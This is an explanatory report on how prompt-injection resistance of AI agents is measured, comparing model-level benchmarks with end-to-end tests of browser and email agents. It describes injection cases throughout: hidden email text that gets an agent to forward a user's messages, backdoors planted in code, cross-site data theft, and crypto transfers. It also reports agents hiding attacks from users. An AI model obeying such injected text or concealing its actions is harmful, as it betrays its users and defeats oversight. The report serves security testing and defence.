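# Model-level benchmarks and end-to-end tests of AI agents against prompt injection

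## The agent, the injected instruction and the product around the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read outside content and take actions for a user, such as searching the web, opening files, sending email or running code. In an indirect prompt injection (injection, for short), an attacker places an instruction in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) contrasts this with direct injection, in which the attacker types the malicious command into the prompt.

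Agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because of how language models take in text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a new case of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate the instructions it should trust from the data it should only process. Current agents generally join the developer's instructions and the task material into one input. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly note that the user's request and the attacker's text arrive as the same kind of tokens, the fragments of text that a model works on. The slides also cite EchoLeak, a real case in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

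Developers and researchers measure an agent's resistance to prompt injection in two main ways. In a model-level benchmark, they run the model in their own simulated environment, without most or all of the product's protections. In an end-to-end test, they attack the product as users receive it and check the final outcome. The two methods often give different results for the same model. Following one attack through a product is the easiest way to see why.

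### One email, from the inbox to the answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One email looks like a routine inquiry from a vendor, but its sender has used white text on a white background to tell the agent to forward the user's recent messages to an outside address. Anthropic used a nearly identical example in its November 2025 post on Claude Opus 4.5.

The request goes first to the harness, the software that feeds content to a model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness fetches the emails and converts them into a form the model can read. If the conversion removes invisible text, the attack ends there. But the harness may well convert the email to plain text, which has no colour, so the model can read the white line as easily as the text around it.

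Next, an injection detector checks the incoming content for injected instructions and can stop the attack by removing or flagging the email. In Google's design for Gemini, the product blocks the response, filters out the bad parts or lets everything through, depending on how much of the material looks malicious.

The harness then adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These can include treating emails as material to summarise and ignoring any commands in them. Google places similar reminders around the content itself. Such instructions stop the attack only if the model follows them instead of the attacker's.

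The model now processes all of this as one input and produces either a summary or a proposed tool call that would forward the messages. Training can make a summary much more likely. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail at this point because the model refuses. But the same post reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

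If the model proposes to forward the messages, an action check examines the tool call and can block it as dangerous before anything leaves the account. The product may then have a confirmation step, which asks the user to approve the action. The attack fails if the user reads the request and declines. OpenAI often builds its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase.

Last, the product displays the answer. A rendering rule, such as Google's refusal to load images from external addresses, can stop an attack that tries to leak data through the answer instead of through a forwarded email. The display also matters because it may be all the user looks at. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an inbox scenario in which the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary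 and presents the rest as normal, so a tester who checked only the summary would miss the attack.

A safeguard is any protection outside the model's weights that can stop an injection or its effects. In the inbox example, everything from the detector to the rendering rule is a safeguard, except the model. The safeguards that apply depend on the surface, which is the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a browser, a desktop, a code repository or an email connector. If the same user asked a browser agent to open the inbox as a web page, the model might receive the email as a screenshot, and a detector built for text couldn't inspect it.

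An injection can also partly succeed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (August 2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent in one harness. By one of its two methods of judging, 5.6% of the runs ended in full success for the attacker and another 2.0% in partial compliance. In 21.6%, the attacker's content reached the model but the run met neither criterion. The other method put partial compliance at 7.3% on the same runs. Calculating a success rate therefore requires deciding how far an attack must get to count.

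### Three ways to count successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers calculate it over scenarios and attempts. A scenario fixes the user's task, the place where the injection goes and the harmful action the attacker wants. Here, those are summarising the inbox, the vendor's email and forwarding messages. An attempt is one try at a scenario. The wording of the injection can differ between attempts, and even identical wording can produce different results because a model's output varies from run to run.

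The figures below are invented. A tester has four scenarios and makes ten attempts at each.

| Scenario | Successful attempts out of 10 | At least one success? | Chance of a success within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in an inbox | 5 | Yes | 91.7% |
| Calendar invitation | 1 | Yes | 30.0% |
| Shared document | 0 | No | 0% |
| Web page | 0 | No | 0% |
| All four | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 30.4% on average |

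The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, here 15%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt, here 50%. The chance of at least one success within k attempts depends on the k the tester picks. For k = 3, it is the chance that three attempts drawn at random from a scenario's ten recorded attempts include a success. For the calendar invitation, which succeeded once, that chance is 30%. For the inbox, 10 of the 120 possible draws contain no success, so the chance is 91.7%. The average over the four scenarios is 30.4%.

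If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the within-k figure equals the attempt-level rate (15%) when k = 1 and the scenario-level rate (50%) when k covers all the attempts. The same results for one agent can therefore be correctly reported as 15%, 30% or 50%.

If every attempt at a scenario has the same independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They find that a prompt with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

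The formula applies to one scenario at a time and gives wrong results if p is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. With the invented average of 15%, it gives an 80% chance of success within ten attempts, although only half the scenarios ever produced a success. CAISI's experiments show the same pattern in real data. Its staff made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated environment. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each attempt, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have had almost no chance of success however often CAISI repeated them.

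When few attempts succeed, the attempt-level and scenario-level success rates can differ greatly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With the company's injection detectors off, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in 0.07% of attempts and 14% of scenarios.

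An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions against 13 models, and 8,648 submissions succeeded. The paper divides successes by tries, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

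The most useful form depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying against one target needs only one success, so the within-k figure fits. For an attacker who sends a single email to a thousand inboxes, the attempt-level rate is more useful. If that rate is 1% and every recipient's agent reads the email, about ten agents forward their users' messages.

### From the weights to the product

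A tester also has to choose how much of the product to attack. The smallest option is the model alone, which consists of its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights need software to run, so the tester supplies a basic harness and a simulated inbox. The developer can run this test, and so can anyone with suitable hardware if the developer has published the weights.

Outside researchers usually reach a closed model through the developer's API, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its output. The tester still writes the system prompt and simulates the tools, but the developer may run its own safeguards behind the API, so the results don't always reflect the weights alone. When the security company Gray Swan tested Claude models for the Fable 5.1 system card, it used no injection-specific safeguards, but Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers were on and sent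 some requests to an older model. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested rival models through their public endpoints, which may include additional safeguards.

Testers can also run the model in a fuller harness built by someone else. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions on the Beam model from the point where the injection appears, using either Gray Swan's own harness or OpenClaw, an open-source agent. This is closer to real use than a bare API call, but it leaves out whatever another company's product would add to the model.

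Testing in the product's own harness with the safeguards switched off comes closer still. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 this way in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts. None succeeded with auto mode on, which adds an injection detector and an action check. Outsiders generally cannot run the test without safeguards, because only the vendor can turn them off.

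The far end of the range is the product as sold. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, which Google runs with and without a given defence to measure what that defence contributes. Results for a model alone and for the product built around it can differ greatly. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards of Anthropic's Chrome extension and 1.4% with the improved ones the company was then releasing.

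This range runs from the weights ("model-level") to the product as sold ("end-to-end"). A model's name is not enough to place a figure on the range. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone.

Claude Cowork always runs its injection detector, whether or not auto mode is on, so no customer has the configuration that produced the 2.64% figure. Customers who leave auto mode off have the detector but not auto mode's action check, and the Fable 5.1 system card gives no browser figure for that setup.

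## How a model-level benchmark produces its score

A model-level benchmark repeats one small experiment many times. The testers write a user's request, build a simulated environment for it and insert an injection. They then run the model, check whether it took the harmful action and average the results. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark works this way, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses it to compare Claude models with those of other companies. Its attacks come from public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues describe the first competition in detail.

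### Building a scenario

That competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them, the agent called tools for areas such as online shopping, healthcare and home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in the other 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. For each scenario, the designers defined what counted as a success.

The harmful actions are deliberately close to the agent's existing task. For example, a coding agent that is fixing a bug might read an injected instruction to add a backdoor to the same codebase. An unrelated instruction would probably be easier for the model to recognise as an attack.

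The environments are partly real and partly invented. The coding scenarios use copies of real open-source repositories, and their conversations begin with material from real coding sessions. For tool use, the designers either wrote the tools' replies in advance or had a language model write them during the run. For computer use, they built simple web pages, such as a booking system, and put the injection in a sidebar, an advertisement or another place an attacker might control.

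When a test starts, most of the conversation already exists, including the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and a piece of outside content with a gap for the attacker's text. The model continues the conversation for a single turn, in which it can make several tool calls. Every injection reaches the model because it is placed directly in the conversation. The score therefore measures what the model does after reading an injection, not how often an agent would come across one.

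A program then compares the model's tool calls or clicks with the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also grades the final answer from 0 to 10 on written criteria, and the attack counts as successful only if the answer scores above 7 on every criterion. One criterion is always whether the answer hides the attack from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both judges, 7 use only the program and 2 use only the language model.

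The second judge, a language model, rejects a large share of the attacks that pass the first. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. On Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed the second judge. Its published rate was 0.5%, so roughly 2% of attempts must have produced the harmful action. For a company that worries more about the damage than about whether the user notices it, the relevant figure is the share of attempts that produced the harmful action.

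### Collecting and selecting the attacks

Members of the public wrote the injections during a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The platform hid the models' names to reduce bias in which ones participants attacked.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 of the scenarios. Participants found a working attack in 13 of these for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%).

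Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That bound seems too low, because a more skilled or patient attacker could do better. The rates also depend on who took part, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on them.

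A competition can't be rerun in exactly the same way on next year's model, so Dziemian and colleagues made a repeatable test by collecting successful attacks and replaying them. They sampled up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks, and ran these against the original 13 models and two others. The success rates were much higher than in the competition, rising from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rose because every attack in the new set had already worked on at least one model, whereas the competition rates included all the failed attempts.

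The mix of attacks also affects the score. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore give strong models scores close to zero, and the set of 2,679 attacks was skewed toward such attacks.

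For the September 2026 version, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios that had transferred well between models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted. Participants often tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking, so a targeted model tends to do worse on the benchmark than one that was not targeted.

Newer models may have an unfair advantage of their own. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave the participating labs the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, to help them improve resistance. A lab that trains on these attacks could lower its score on similar ones without gaining as much protection against new ones. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, Gray Swan keeps benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. It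 also keeps collecting new attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the October 2026 relaunch. By December, Gray Swan was publishing results for version 2.0 of the injection benchmark.

### Claude Fable 5.1 on the September 2026 version

Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. All the models ran with extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

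| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's overall score of 1.0% combines very different results across surfaces. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A benchmark with a larger share of computer-use scenarios would have given the same model a worse overall score. For someone who wants Fable 5.1 to operate a desktop, the 4.1% is the more relevant figure. In the first competition, by contrast, tool use was the weakest surface for most models, though not for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

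The scores are based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic's counts for Fable 5.1 add up to five in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. Opus 5's 0.4% is well outside that range, so the difference between the two models is probably real. But 7,124 runs of 1,804 attacks must include many repeats of the same attack, so the runs are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

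These scores also only approximate a bare model's. The injection-specific safeguards were off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. The older Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, although attacks on this benchmark succeeded about equally rarely with either model. Any safeguards behind the rivals' public endpoints would most likely have lowered the rivals' attack success rates, so they can't easily explain why those rates are higher than Claude's. Such safeguards are a bigger problem for comparing two rivals, because one may have had protection that the other lacked.

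Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. Its summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Digital Matters' blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that users paste in themselves. A benchmark that places its injections only in tool results and web pages would not detect this weakness. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes a clear improvement in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

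### INFUSE and whole jobs in a terminal

Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent one turn, while *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has it complete a whole job in a terminal. *INFUSE* contains 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and 56 attack scenarios, such as stealing login credentials or creating an administrator account. The agent works in a container, a software environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and issues one command per turn. With these commands, it can read files, install packages and contact outside services, much as a real coding agent does. It encounters the injection as it works, for instance in a configuration file, a file name or a program's output.

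Nguyen and colleagues ran the tasks with and without attacks, so they could also measure whether an attack stopped the agent from finishing the user's work. They scored each attack in two ways. Before the container shut down, a program checked for evidence that the attack had succeeded, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. Separately, a language model read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. An agent that only quoted or discussed the injected text did not count as having failed.

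The tests covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs. The mean attack success rate was 19.6% as judged by the language model and 15.4% as judged by the program, probably partly because an agent can start on the attacker's task without completing it. By the language model's judgement, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. More capable models were only slightly safer (the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28). Models that took more steps to complete the tasks when not under attack tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, though, attacks succeeded no more often in longer runs than in shorter ones, so the number of steps alone is unlikely to be the cause.

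Nguyen and colleagues call INFUSE an end-to-end benchmark because it covers a job from start to finish. It is still a model-level benchmark, since the models run in a basic research harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, and not in a finished product. The difference matters because a product's system prompt may already contain protective instructions. On a subset of tests with high attack success, adding such instructions to the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though certain models then did worse on the user's task.

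The earlier standard was AgentDojo (2024), which gives an agent separate sets of tools for areas such as email, banking and shopping. Nguyen and colleagues criticise its fixed set of tasks, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that it covers neither coding nor computer use.

### The case for testing the model alone

The method's main strength is that testers can run the same attacks in the same harness on every new model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks and simulated environments were the same, so the improvement came from the model or from something that Google runs behind its API. When a model's weights are open, testers can rule out the second explanation by running the model themselves.

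The same approach can measure the effect of a single setting. Attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2 succeeded 35% of the time with thinking turned off and 30% with it on, which suggests that reasoning before acting gave that model some protection. However, only the averages are repeatable. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them against the same model.

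Developers can also run a benchmark before release, as Anthropic did with the final version of Fable 5.1. A developer who tests earlier versions as well can respond to a poor result with more training. After release, adding a safeguard around the model is usually quicker than retraining it.

Another argument for model-level benchmarks is that results for a finished product go out of date quickly. A vendor can change a system prompt or a detector at any time, and outsiders may not notice. The models change quickly too. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1, and released Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in between. A benchmark with fixed attacks can measure all four on the same scale. Product tests of the four would each include whatever safeguards were running that week, which would make it much harder to tell whether the models themselves had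 improved.

Model-level results are most useful to developers who don't use the vendor's own product. Someone who builds an email agent on an API writes the harness themselves and may not get the injection detector and action check that protect users of Claude Cowork. Open-weight models, such as seven of the 19 in INFUSE, may have no vendor product. These developers need to know how well the model resists attacks by itself, and they can learn very little about that from a 0% result for a product with several safeguards.

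### What the score leaves out

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the model it is testing. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attack patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones. Fixed tests also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

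Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses fixed attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 had a 0.4% chance of success across all surfaces. The same system card reports that an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts in coding environments with the injection detectors off. Gray Swan had trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic considers the conditions far more favourable to the attacker than real ones. Even so, 0.4% is clearly not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The benchmark's figure is low because its attacks are fixed, not because it tests at the model level, since the automated attacker was also tested without the product's injection safeguards.

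An agent that refused every request would be useless, but it would have a perfect 0% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. INFUSE deals with this by checking whether the agent completes the user's task.

The largest omission from a model-level benchmark is the product built around the model. If an injected email gets the model to forward messages, the benchmark counts the attack as a success, even if the product's detector would have removed the email or its action check would have blocked the forwarding. The benchmark can also miss attacks that would succeed against the product. For example, if an email application loads images from any address in the agent's answer, an attacker could leak data through the answer alone, but a benchmark that checks only for harmful tool calls would count the attack as a failure.

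## How a finished product is tested from outside

An end-to-end test can catch an attack like that. Outsiders usually have to run it as a black-box test, in which they see only inputs and outcomes, not the prompts, detectors or code inside the product.

### The steps of a black-box test

To test the inbox agent, the tester installs the product as a customer would, paying for a subscription if the free version does too little. They open accounts just for the test and fill the mailbox with invented messages. One message contains a made-up detail that appears nowhere else, such as a booking number. If that detail later arrives at an address the tester controls, it must have come from the mailbox.

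The tester then sends the injection from a second account and gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the inbox. A real attacker can't choose what the user types, so a request like "do whatever my emails say" would make the attack much easier than it is in practice.

After the run, the tester checks wherever the harm would show, including the sent folder, the receiving address, the account settings and the answer itself. They also need a control run without the injection, because they could otherwise easily blame the injection for a leak that happens without it. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise a page with another site's page embedded in it and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data from the embedded page into the box in every run,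 with no attacker involved.

The tester repeats the run several times, each time in a new conversation, but the product may still retain information from earlier ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. Near the end of their experiments, Comet could still list facts from pages it had read in earlier tests.

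For each run, testers log the date, the product's version, the model selected and the settings. If the product has a confirmation step, the result also depends on whether the tester clicks "yes", so testers need to set a rule for this beforehand and report it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, for example, set Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to act without asking.

### Seven browsers and the barrier between websites

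Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington studied how browser agents interact with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's data. This policy is why someone can safely open a malicious page next to their bank's. But it only restricts the scripts on a page, so an agent that can read both pages and type into one can still carry data between them. The agent's own resistance to injections may then be the only remaining protection.

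The researchers tested the latest stable versions of seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. Their test pages, on two domains of their own, contained nothing private. Each page named different animals that a fictional Alice likes. Only the embedded page mentioned horses, so if an agent looking at the outer page answered that Alice likes horses, it must have read the embedded page. The researchers recorded that an agent did something if it succeeded once. When an agent failed, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

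| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed what the page said to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, after an update | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
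| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read across the barrier between sites and type into a page. An attacker needs both abilities to steal data this way. Edge read open tabs from different sites without asking permission, but it couldn't type into them.

The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas. Their page got the agent to summarise an embedded page from another site and enter the summary into a form, which was then automatically submitted to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking data from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because advertisements are often embedded pages, while sites that hold secrets usually don't let other sites embed them.

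The study gives little idea of how often such an attack would succeed. In the test behind the table's last column, the user asked the agent to take any action the page specified, a request a real attacker can't count on a user making. Three of the four capable agents still refused, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write better injections.

Wang and colleagues measured leak rates for two of the products and published them in June 2026. They wrote injections to suit each page and counted a run as a leak only if the agent entered text that exactly matched the private data they had planted. Adding their results together gives 99 leaks in 150 runs (66%) for Atlas, running GPT-5.5, and 92 in 150 (61%) for Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both products may have changed since the winter, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, Comet's refusals in the first study were clearly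 a poor guide to how it would respond to a better-written attack.

Whether data crosses the barrier between websites is also an imperfect measure of harm. An agent that collects ingredients on a recipe site and puts them in a shop's basket carries data across that barrier at the user's request. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a leak within a single site, in which a message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile there. A test that only checks whether data crosses between sites would miss this leak.

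Some attacks aim only to make an agent give bad advice, which doesn't require it to type anything or transfer data. For *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), researchers put a page of manipulated reviews on their own domain and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. Under one attack, Edge and Brave chose the attacker's listing every time, although both had been among the more restricted products in the Washington tests.

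All seven vendors had more than 60 days' notice before the Washington paper came out. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. A later University of Washington news release lists Perplexity as also having declined. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since the researchers call the injection in their demonstration simplified, but the data did reach the attacker's server.

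Microsoft, whose browser was one of the safer ones in the tests, helped fund the study through gifts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their prompts and test pages, so others can check the result, although a repeat today would test newer products. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) dates the general release of Claude's Chrome extension to August 2026, about six months after the tests.

### LivePI, between a simulation and a commercial product

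In *LivePI* (version dated May 2026), Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban measured success rates on a working agent they set up themselves. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to real accounts opened for the purpose: Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Before each run, a script restored the files of an invented user.

Each test case combines an input surface, an attack family and a malicious goal. The attacker's content arrives through one of seven input surfaces: three group chats, email, a local document, a code repository and a public tutorial page. The twelve attack families include a fake record of approvals and an ordinary checklist with a harmful last item. The five goals are to send out files related to a cryptocurrency wallet, turn off the firewall, run an untrusted script, forward a summary of the inbox and transfer cryptocurrency.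 Excluding infeasible combinations left 169 test cases out of a possible 420.

An attack counted as successful only if the injection influenced the agent and the agent achieved the malicious goal. A language model judged this from the record of the run. For goals with a concrete effect, the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails, transaction records and firewall settings.

| Input surface (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
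|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorial page (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Five models from five developers all failed every group-chat case, which suggests the models were not the main cause. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found a likely explanation. The harness labels a message from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, whereas it labels emails and web pages as tool results. The model therefore can't reliably tell a stranger's request from its owner's. A group member's open request to the agent is arguably closer to a direct injection than an indirect one, but the flaw is real either way. A benchmark that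 runs the same models in its own harness wouldn't reveal it.

The flaw also distorts the comparison between models. It accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without the group chats, the attack success rate falls from 10.7% to 1.9% for Opus and from 27.2% to 20.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Excluding the chats therefore raises the ratio between the two models' rates from about two and a half to about ten. The second ratio is more useful to someone choosing a model for a different harness.

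Other parts of the table are less certain. The repository row has only four cases, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some results could be due to chance. They also picked ten of the twelve attack families from 77 candidate templates during pilot runs, and this selection may have favoured templates that worked.

The researchers then added a defence with two layers, a filter on what the model reads and a check on each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls, or 1%. But Zhao and colleagues had written seven rules for the kinds of resources that the benchmark attacks, such as wallet files and firewall settings, and they warn against reading the result as general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped when the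 defence paused it for human approval, so the rate is 0% only if the human refuses every time.

LivePI is more realistic than a simulation because the agent's actions have real effects. A harmful email has to be sent through a real mail account, with working logins and permissions, while in a simulated inbox it is only a proposed tool call. The setup still differs from a commercial product, because Zhao and colleagues chose the accounts, permissions and server settings, and could read the code and add their own defence. With Atlas or Comet, the vendor controls most of that. The results also come from a single configuration. OpenClaw's default lets anyone in a group give the agent instructions, and an owner who changed that setting might get very different results in the first row.

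### What the tester cannot see

Suppose two email agents each receive 20 injected emails and leak nothing. In the first, the model ignored every injection. In the second, the model tried to forward the user's messages ten times, and an action check blocked all ten. An outside tester would see the same result for both. But the second product relies on a single safeguard, and if an attacker got past it, the model would still follow half the injections.

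Chrome's design can hide such near misses. Google says that when its checker, the Critic, rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which then makes a new plan. The planner can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. An agent that followed an injection, had its action rejected and then finished the user's task could therefore look the same as one that ignored the injection from the start.

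A black-box tester often can't tell whether an agent is unable to do something or refuses to do it. The distinction matters because a better-written injection may overcome a refusal but not a missing capability. Firefox was a rare exception because it displays the prompt it generates for the model, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner could see that the text of embedded pages wasn't included. For Copilot, they had to infer the same thing from its repeated answers that the page had no embedded content. Asking an agent how it works is also unreliable, since a model can describe itself wrongly.

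Products can also change during a test. In a public change in late January 2026, Google gave Gemini the ability to type into web pages, which it had lacked in the researchers' earlier experiments. The standard mode of Atlas sometimes included embedded content in early trials but consistently left it out later. OpenAI might have changed something, or the early answers might have varied by chance.

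A vendor can replace a model or edit a system prompt on its own servers without updating the app, so testers can't rely on the version number to tell whether the product has changed. They can check by rerunning a few fixed cases at the beginning and end of a study, but a handful of runs will reveal only large changes.

### What a record of tool calls adds

Even a little inside information can make a test much more effective. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that sees the sequence of tools an agent calls, which they call grey-box testing. A black-box attacker would learn only whether an attack had worked. In *VeriGrey*, a language model rewrites an injection, and the system runs the agent on the new version. If the attack fails but the agent calls tools in an order the system hasn't seen before, the system keeps that version and develops it further.

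On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs per task and GPT-4.1 as the model, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals at least once. The researchers' own black-box attacker achieved 37.7%. Seeing the tool calls explains only part of this 33-point gap, because VeriGrey also tailors its injections to the user's task, which an outsider can often do as well. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the information about tool calls, the rate fell by 11.1 points, to 59.6%. The information helped more on the hardest goals, which usually take more steps, doubling the rate from 21.6% to 43.3%.

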